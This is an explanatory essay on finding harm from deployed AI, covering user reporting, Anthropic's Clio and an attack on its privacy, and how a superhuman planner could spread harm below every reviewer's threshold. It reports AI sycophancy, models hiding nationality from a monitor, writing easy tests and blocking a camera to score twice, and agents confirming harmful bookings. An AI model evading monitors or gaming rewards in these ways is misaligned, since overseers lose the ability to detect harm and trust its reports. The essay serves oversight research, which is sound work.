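OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to take testers' unease more seriously, to let poor behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to announce even subtle updates. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model. Taking testers' unease more seriously might also catch faults that nobody has thought to test for, which the new tests will miss.

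### Why people noticed

Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that this harm was unusually well suited to discovery through social media. It seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, so anyone who read a complaint could try the same thing. The examples were often funny or alarming, and likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many people agreed. The change was also sudden, so people could easily compare the model with the previous week's version.

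At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have fed "spiritual delusions". Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them and withdrawing it could not fix them. National magazines covered the stories as accounts of individual lives, but no comparably quick response followed. Dai's group speculate that this was partly because Reddit showed less clearly than Twitter how widespread the problem was, and they accept that the problem was also harder to solve.

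A rare harm would attract even less attention. Suppose a fault seriously harms one in 100,000 of those 500 million users, or 5,000 people. If 1% of them write about it online, there will be 50 posts, scattered over several sites and worded in different ways. Most readers who test the chatbot will find nothing wrong.

### Asking the people affected to report

Dai and her colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system would report specific experiences with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and certain findings would lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they reveal little about how any one system behaves.

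One model for the proposal is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the CDC and the FDA run. A single report of illness after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. Officials therefore look for problems reported more often than expected after a particular vaccine, and then investigate. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, but only a later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the extra risk seemed to be limited to younger men. Dai's group argue that officials could have learned this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

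A system for collecting complaints can get every customer who complains an answer without stopping the practice they complained about. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, runs a complaints database and passes each complaint to the financial company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai's group know of no enforcement action or law that resulted.

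What gets done about the reports depends largely on who administers them. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix it fastest, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. A hospital that buys AI software to write up doctors' appointments can't fix it, but can warn staff and press the supplier. For instance, if clinicians' reports showed that the software often made mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital could tell clinicians to check notes that mention those medicines.

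An outside group can use publicity or the courts, but it has little data of its own and often no lasting source of money. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. By contrast, a project that pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay records led directly to legislation.

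Reports can also mislead if some people are more willing to make them than others. Suppose a chatbot harms 200 people in one community and 100 in another of the same size. If 5% of victims in the first community and 20% in the second report the harm, the administrator receives 10 reports from the first and 20 from the second, and wrongly concludes that the second has the bigger problem. Statisticians can correct for this if they can estimate how often each group reports. Organized campaigns of false reports would be harder to deal with. It is largely unknown how serious these problems are, because Dai's group found no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

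### Sorting conversations into groups

A company can also look for patterns in conversations without waiting for complaints. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Clio turns the answers into embeddings and clusters similar ones. Another model then writes a title and short summary for each cluster. In research use, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any that still reveal private information. Analysts see the summaries and the size of each cluster, but not the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

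Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, although real conversations may be less tidy than artificial ones. The test did not measure how often Clio would find a harm.

Its findings in practice are better evidence. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were a coordinated network using Claude to produce spam, and banned them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. These cases resemble the ice cream outbreak, in which the link between patients mattered more than anything about one patient.

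Clio also exposed consistent mistakes in Anthropic's other safety software. The software often raised false alarms about requests for help with a CV and about the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons, and it often missed sexually explicit material in translation requests. Someone reviewing one false alarm at a time might have taken each for an isolated mistake.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups run their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations. A team at Stanford found that more than half of the conversations in its study involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Researchers at Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, though either could have influenced the other. Early results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggested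 that newer models saved programmers more time.

The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster, whereas food poisoning investigators can call the patients when they see a suspicious pattern.

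### What each method can miss

Reports come only from people who notice a problem. A man whose chatbot has praised every business idea he has had for six months may be delighted with it, but his wife may not be. Dai's group suggest that a reporting system could accept reports from relatives, including accounts of a change over several weeks. Clio doesn't need a complaint, but it can analyse only what appears in the conversations, so it would miss that the man had remortgaged the house if he never told the chatbot.

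Clio can't easily detect slow changes in one person because it sorts conversations, not people. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, but over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider other explanations. Clio could put all of these conversations in an ordinary cluster about relationships. To see the change, an analyst would have to put the user's conversations in order, then check whether the same thing happens to many users. Outside researchers cannot currently do this because Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study and does not follow the same people over time.

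Averages can hide a group that is badly affected. Suppose a million lonely people use a chatbot, and 95% of them gain one point on a ten-point scale of well-being while 5% lose five points. The average rises by 0.7 points, even though 50,000 people are much worse off. Li and colleagues recommend looking at subgroups but warn that poorly designed comparisons can produce false findings, since anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that, by chance, looks harmed.

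The harmed users also may not belong to a group that anyone has thought to check. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, points out that two people of the same race and gender may react quite differently to the same answer, and that one person's reaction may change over time. A chatbot that adapts to its user could instead learn from each person's objections. But people whose needs differ from the chatbot's defaults would then have to object more often and reveal more about themselves to get equally good service.

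Harms to people who never use the chatbot are the hardest for Clio to find. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI summary, or a job applicant whom a manager rejected on a chatbot's advice, has no conversation to analyse. Either could file a report if the system accepted reports from non-users and they knew that AI had played a part.

### Whether developers have a duty to look

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers owe it to their users to monitor for gradual harm. A fiduciary, such as a trustee who manages somebody else's money, has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange thinks developers of AI assistants are in a similar position when people use the assistants for months, because developers control how the assistants behave, users can't check what the developers do, and the assistants' design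 encourages people to rely on them.

A fiduciary also has to seek out the information it needs to judge competently. Users who read their own conversations one message at a time are unlikely to notice a change that takes months, but the developer has every user's records. Lange concludes that a developer who could detect such a pattern and does not look is at fault, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. The developer should also keep written procedures for responding when monitoring finds a problem, because otherwise an alarm may change nothing, as with the permits in British Columbia.

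Developers might say that monitoring costs too much. Lange proposes that independent reviewers check this claim, with access to the developer's cost estimates and authority to publish their findings. Independent review would also help with a conflict of interest, since a company that profits when people use its chatbot for hours has little reason to look for harm from long use.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law should treat technology companies as fiduciaries. Critics doubt that anyone could enforce fiduciary duties over so many users, and worry that the label would displace stronger regulation. Lange limits the claim to assistants that people use over a long period, and presents it as an addition to regulation. The case for a duty to monitor may not need the fiduciary label, since it rests mostly on the fact that only developers have the records. Relatives can notice a single delusion,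 as the Reddit threads showed, but they can't compare thousands of users. The argument doesn't apply to models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no records of that use.

Lange also acknowledges that a duty to know gives the developer power over users, because it has to observe them more closely than they can observe themselves. Clio has fewer privacy protections when Anthropic uses it to enforce its rules. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and lets staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic restricts these results to a small number of authorized employees and does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster. But the methods that identified a spam network could also identify people with unpopular political views, and Tamkin and colleagues list interference with civil liberties among the risks of such tools. A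 company that knew which users were growing dependent on its chatbot could use that knowledge to help them or to sell them a more expensive subscription.

Li and colleagues also want developers to study long-term use, but say this must not justify "unlimited surveillance". They recommend asking for consent, collecting only the data needed, deleting it after a limited time, and letting users see and control what the chatbot remembers about them.

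### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Even a clear pattern may not show what caused it. If people who talk to a chatbot for hours become more isolated, the chatbot may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Li and colleagues cite a four-week experiment that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. These assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the experiment could not show that the extra use caused the worse outcomes.

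Pooling more records does not remove a bias that they all share, such as the effect of a hot summer on salmonella counts. To avoid this, researchers need to vary the chatbot's behaviour at random. In a three-week study that Li and colleagues describe, repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life social contact.

Developers already run A/B tests, so they are well placed to run longer experiments of this kind. They could give consenting users a more or less agreeable version for several months and measure their well-being and friendships instead of their thumbs-up ratings. In the meantime, a pattern can justify an investigation before anyone has proved the cause, as it does with vaccines. Li and colleagues suggest trying easily reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops, and restricting people's use only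 when there is good evidence that it is likely to harm them.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and may not want a company to analyse these conversations even in bulk. Anthropic's main answer is that nobody reads them during research and the analysis produces only general summaries. In an early audit of 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final clusters.

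*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that these protections can fail. The researchers built their own copy of Clio and gave it artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. An attacker who could add conversations to the data, and who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom, recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. When the attack returned an answer, it was almost always correct. The attack succeeded less often in larger pools of conversations, and the researchers did not test it on Anthropic's live system.

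Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic considers the kind of attack in *CLIOPATRA* possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations, and those conversations would also have to be selected in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic.

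Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack. Now that outside researchers can design studies, they or people they know could learn the details in advance. Annamalai's group want formal guarantees that mathematically limit how much the published results can reveal about any one person. At least one other system for analysing chatbot conversations offers such guarantees. Tamkin and colleagues chose not to rely on them because they are difficult to apply to written summaries. The two groups disagree partly about how determined an attacker to plan for. A successful attack on the copy does not show how likely one is on the real system.

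Lange raises the opposite worry, that developers will use privacy as an excuse. A company could design its service so it can't detect gradual harm, then say it did so to protect users. Lange would accept this design if privacy was the real reason, but not if the company wanted to avoid knowing about the harm. Lange would also require the company to document its reasons so that others could review them. Lange leaves open how to weigh the duty to monitor against encryption or a user's refusal to take part.

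Protecting individuals can also hide small groups. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. Patterns below this review threshold disappear from the results. Suppose the threshold is 50 conversations and a study covers 250,000. A harmful pattern that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations will appear about 25 times, and Clio will discard it. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that pattern would occur a thousand times daily. A study of a million conversations would contain about 100 examples, enough to pass the threshold, and would cost roughly $500 at the 2024 price.

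## Whether a superhuman planner could exploit the gaps between reviewers

A harmful pattern in chatbot conversations may fall below the minimum cluster size by chance, but a planner who knew the minimum could keep it there on purpose. Power companies did much the same when they met local pollution limits by building tall smokestacks, which took only ordinary engineering. The fear is that a superhuman planner could keep a plan's harms below the threshold of every reviewer at once.

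### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises: the planner can predict what each reviewer will notice, it can choose where the effects of its plan fall, and the reviewers do not pool what they see. If all three are true, the planner can keep the harm each reviewer sees just below the level that reviewer would object to, however large the total harm becomes.

Predicting reviewers takes no special intelligence when the thresholds are public, as they are for American mergers. People who rely on their own judgement are harder to predict. A farmer may object to a road because it cuts off an unmapped spring, and a planner that doesn't know about the spring won't predict the objection. The planner also has to be right about every reviewer to avoid all objections. If it has a 99% chance of judging each of 400 reviewers correctly, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that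 nobody objects is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%. With 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 67%.

Whether a few mistakes matter depends on what officials do with an objection. If a single objection makes them examine the whole plan, the less accurate planner will hardly ever succeed. If they only drop the part the objector complained about, four objections out of 400 leave 99% of the harm in place. Officials who receive many ordinary complaints may only have time to drop the disputed part.

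The premise that a planner can choose where effects fall is false for many plans. A dam floods the valley behind it, and 400 small quarries cost more to run than one large one. Prices, software settings and text are much easier to adjust a little everywhere. A planner who sets prices for a supermarket chain can add a cent to every item as easily as a dollar to a few. The premise is therefore most plausible for AI systems that already deal with millions of people.

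The last premise is about the reviewers, so people can make it false, as American laboratories did when they set up PulseNet.

### How much harm could stay hidden

In the salmonella example, chance moves the count in each of the 400 districts by about 10 and the national total by about 200. If the reviewer in each district raises the alarm at a standard score of 3, a planner could add up to about 30 cases per district, or 12,000 in all, without an alarm. If somebody pools the counts and uses the same score, the alarm goes off at 600 added cases.

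To add 12,000 cases without setting off an alarm, the planner would have to know how chance had moved each district's count and add just enough cases to keep it below the threshold. Without that knowledge, adding 30 cases per district would set off about half the alarms. Even 10 per district, or 4,000 in all, would set off about nine alarms, whereas chance alone sets off roughly one in every two rounds of counting. An official who saw only the number of alarms would have good reason to investigate.

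The pooled limit of 600 is also optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]), where *n* is the number of reviewers. With 400 reviewers, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 200 to about 447, and the limit to about 1,340, because there are nearly 80,000 pairs. Adding more reviewers then helps little, since the planner can still hide about 3 cases per district (3 × 10 × √0.01) however many there are.

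The limit also rises if officials watch many quantities at once. At an alarm score of 3, a million quantities would produce about 1,350 false alarms in every round. To keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, officials would have to raise the score to about 5.3. Watching a million quantities therefore less than doubles the limit, from 3 × 200, or 600, to 5.3 × 200, or about 1,060. But the limit applies to each quantity separately, so a planner who harmed people in a thousand different ways could cause harm up to the limit in each, unless somebody converted the harms into a common unit and added those up too.

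| How reviewers work | Most harm that can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 400 reviewers, each alone | 12,000 |
| Pooled, independent errors | 600 |
| Pooled, correlation of 0.01 | 1,340 |
| Pooled, a million quantities watched | 1,060 in each quantity |
| Pooled, a million quantities and a correlation of 0.01 | 2,370 in each quantity |
| Nobody measures the quantity | No limit |

The last row is the most worrying, because a capable planner will tend to push harm into whatever nobody measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In the paper's model, people care about several things that compete for the same resources, but they tell an AI to maximize only some of them. If the AI settles on a best result, it will have reduced everything they left out to its lowest possible level, because otherwise it could still improve the result by taking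 resources from those things.

One of their examples is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 for each. If the AI maximizes only revenue and engagement, it raises those scores to about 7.1 each and pushes the other two to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total falls to about 14, so the website is worse by the designers' own standards even though both measured scores have improved.

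### Harmful plans can survive without any intent

The planner in that model is not trying to hurt anyone, and review can produce a similar result even when the planner is not optimizing against it. Suppose a planner drafts 1,000 plans in good faith, of which 900 are harmless, 50 do concentrated harm and 50 do harm that is spread thinly. Local reviewers reject every plan with concentrated harm and approve the rest. Of the 950 approved plans, 50, or one in 19, are harmful. Review has roughly halved the share of harmful plans, but the reviewers can't detect any of those that remain. They may come to trust the planner because no plan they approve seems to hurt anyone.

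The risk stays at one in 19 if officials choose among the surviving plans at random, or if they choose the most attractive plan and harm is unrelated to attractiveness. But accepting harm often makes a plan more attractive. For example, a power station is cheaper to build without a scrubber, and the plan may show the saving but not the acid rain.

Suppose the plans' attractiveness follows a bell curve, and that spreading harm across other people makes a plan more attractive by one standard deviation on average. The chance that the most attractive surviving plan is harmful is then about one half. If the planner drafts a hundred times as many plans in the same proportions, the chance rises to nearly 80%, because the harmful plans' advantage matters most among the most attractive plans. A planner that can search more plans is therefore more dangerous here, even if it is no more malicious.

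If developers train a planner on reviewers' verdicts, the same kind of selection shapes the planner. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training an AI against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

### What experiments with AI systems have found

There appears to be no published case of an AI model deliberately spreading harm over many people so that none of them would object. Researchers have found AI agents causing or overlooking harm, but in those cases no one was trying to hide it.

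Teams of agents are one example. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that, on 12 tasks, teams were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at behaving as their developers intended. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

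In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

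Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will also do so on another.

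Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Much of this gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as somebody else's job. The gap shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

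The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. This brought teams back to the level of single agents in the sepsis task, and came close for every model but one in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for its safety did not reliably help either.

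This matters for distributed review because asking 400 people to keep the total in mind may achieve less than giving one person the job of checking it and the power to act. The evidence has limits, though. The researchers built the conflict between safety and cost into the tasks, and another AI model judged from the transcripts who had tested or ignored what. In the news task, these behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that separate users' agents in a real shared workspace may have no team lead.

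A single agent can also miss harm that arises from a combination of facts. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents office tasks in which every screen was harmless by itself. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The agent can read on one page that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and on another that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. One group of models, made up of general-purpose open-weight (downloadable) models and leading commercial models, went through with such requests in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the configuration. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rates fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

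These agents had nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact. Those that reasoned before acting often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. A second group, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, did harm in at most 3.6% of runs, although several left many harmless tasks unfinished. The experiment suggests that collecting all the relevant facts together is not enough to prevent harm if whoever holds them fails to combine them or act on the result.

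### Setting AI evaluators against the planner

One reply to the argument is that people could use other AI systems to help review a superhuman planner. These systems could read the entire plan, even if it contained ten thousand small changes, and look for the combined effects of those changes. Their developers could reward them for finding harm that the planner or a rival evaluator had missed.

If the evaluators vote, however, their errors may be far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Ten judges based on five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same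 mistake together nearly eight times as often as they would have with independent errors.

If the 400 reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.21, the limit on hidden harm would be about 5,500 instead of 600. At 0.56 it would be about 9,000, three-quarters of the 12,000 that separate reviewers let through. These figures are only rough, because choosing the worse of two answers is a different kind of error from miscounting cases.

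The problem may grow as models improve. Both *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more capable models tend to be more similar. Copies of one model can be even more alike. In a test reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, in each of 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose the same server, and the ten that couldn't get a place then all switched to the other.

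Variety among the judges helps somewhat. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

Evaluators could also argue with the planner in front of a weaker judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated that such debates would lead to the right answer 51.7% of the time if the debaters were 400 Elo points stronger than the judge, and less often as the gap widened. In chess, a 400-point gap means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. The debates concerned factual questions with known answers. The method also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and two systems with the same blind spot would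 not raise it.

Competing evaluators therefore seem most useful when they do what local reviewers don't, such as adding up effects or searching for dangerous combinations. If hundreds of them voted on separate parts of a plan, they would still miss harms that no single part reveals, and they would add shared errors.

### Giving reviewers overlapping areas

Another reply is to let each reviewer see more than their own district. Suppose each of the 400 reviewers also receives the counts from 19 other districts, so that every district appears in 20 reviewers' figures. Chance variation in a group of 20 districts is 10 × √20, or about 45, so a reviewer raises the alarm at about 134 extra cases, or 6.7 per district. The planner can now hide at most about 2,700 cases nationwide. In general, if each reviewer sees *m* districts, the limit is 12,000/√*m*. This is weaker than full pooling, but it doesn't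 depend on a single national office that might be careless or under political pressure.

Neighbouring districts share the same hot summers, so their errors are more likely to be correlated than those of distant districts. Choosing distant districts also makes it easier to notice some emergent harms. For example, a farmer who compared notes with 19 others across the region would soon discover that they had all planted the same variety of potato.

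But a reviewer who sees a problem may be unable to stop it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) illustrates this with three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste in one of two lakes, and if two factories use the same lake, its fish die. If all three choose at once, no factory can guarantee that the fish in every lake will survive, because the other two might choose the same lake. Under the paper's definition, a party is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm by itself, so nobody is responsible for the dead fish.

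If the factories choose in turn and one company controls the last two, that company can always send the three loads to different lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. In a larger example, three AI agents control two factories each, and whenever fish die, at least two of the agents could have prevented it. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient method for working out whether control can be divided in this way. The method assumes that everyone knows how much waste a lake can take, which real regulators may not. Even so, the examples show why overlapping reviewers need some power over the whole area they watch, as Blueberry did when the permits continued despite its good map of the entire claim area.

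### Caps that do not depend on a forecast

A cap on the total, such as the one on sulphur dioxide emissions, is harder to get around, because the planner gains nothing by splitting the harm among reviewers and officials can enforce the cap without predicting what the plan will do.

*Low impact agency* (2023) explains that an AI asked to keep its own impact low needs a picture of the world without its action, a measure of impact and a model that predicts what the action will do. A regulator who enforces a cap on impact has an advantage because, of these three, the regulator needs only the measure.

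A cap also covers only what officials count, and the planner will probably switch to whatever they don't. If the cheapest way to meet a cap on sulphur dioxide is a process that releases an uncapped poison, a planner that only minimises cost within the cap will use it. Caps on broad inputs, such as land, energy or money, are harder to get around, because most large effects require a lot of at least one of these. But they restrict useful plans as well as harmful ones, and some harms need very few resources. For example, a recommendation system could make a country's reading habits more uniform without using more electricity.

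### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves in advance

Developers could instead change how they train the planner. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to high rewards. It ordinarily learns from all the rewards that follow an action, so it may learn to take a first step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. An overseer who checks one step at a time may not see that purpose.

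MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") removes this incentive. The system learns only from the reward for its current step. An overseer adds to that reward a forecast of how useful the step will be later, which keeps the system from becoming short-sighted. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings. In the most relevant one, a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively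 for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. The monitor caught almost none of this. With MONA, the model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The other two settings gave similar results. With ordinary training, a model that wrote both a program and its tests learned to write easy tests, while a model trained with MONA wrote better programs. In a simple game, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, but a MONA agent didn't.

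Of these studies, the loan experiment also comes closest to showing the kind of planner people fear. Nobody told the model to hide anything, and no sentence in its summaries would have alarmed a reader. But the model got past a single monitor, not many people who would each bear a share of the harm.

MONA would help against a planner that takes one harmless-looking step to profit from the next. It would help less against harm that accumulates across steps. If each of 400 steps is worth taking on its own and adds 30 cases of illness in a different district, the system needs no long-term strategy to take them all. An overseer who forecasts the value of each step separately would approve every one. MONA also wouldn't address a single step that affects all 400 districts at once, because it only removes incentives to take one step for the sake of a later one.

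Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. This can make the total harm harder to see, since each smaller step does less harm and is easier to overlook. The overseer would also have to keep a running total of the harm, or approval would have to come from someone who did.

The overseer's forecasting method also matters. When the researchers based approval on what happened after another model finished the task, the hidden use of nationality returned. They warn that a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might notice the trick and bet that it would earn a high reward, leading the overseer to approve it. Officials could still use pooled results to halt a plan that is doing harm, but developers who fed those results back as rewards would lose much of MONA's protection.

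MONA also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. The researchers therefore intended MONA for systems whose tricks people could no longer expect to detect, and did not recommend it for the much less capable systems of early 2025.

### How much the person who pools has to understand

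People can check a superhuman planner's totals for aggregate harm in something they already measure, even if they don't understand the world as well as the planner does. Minnesota's health officials noticed the ice cream outbreak without knowing anything about the tanker trucks. They needed only a good estimate of the normal number of cases.

The planner's better understanding matters more when people decide what to measure. If it knows of a chemical reaction that no human scientist has discovered, nobody will be watching for the product. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) suggests a method that doesn't require designers to guess how an AI might do harm. The AI would lose points if its actions changed the likely values of millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the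 closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The designers would need to choose quantities so varied that the AI could hardly change the world much without disturbing some of them.

In this scheme the AI estimates its own effects, so the designers don't have to measure the quantities, but they do have to ensure that it estimates them honestly. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI that had already taken control of the world could set the quantities to any values, so the penalty has to discourage it from taking control in the first place. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has since adapted related methods to language-model agents, with formal guarantees that apply while the agents are working.

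Predicting emergent harm takes more understanding than adding up its causes. An official can add up the nutrients entering a lake and still not know how much will turn the water green. A planner with a better model of the lake could stay within every limit the official thought safe and still turn the water green. The official can allow for ignorance by setting the limit well below the best estimate of the tipping point, but this would block some harmless projects.

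The planner also has an advantage in timing, because reviewers must approve a plan before there are any actual cases to count. They can pool only forecasts, and the planner's are probably better than theirs. Officials can reduce this disadvantage by trying a plan in a few places first. In the 400-district example, a trial in 20 districts would reveal any plan that added more than about 6.7 cases to each, even though a single district could not detect an increase of fewer than 30. A trial works less well when the harm depends on how many people take part, as with the loss of variety from AI writing help.
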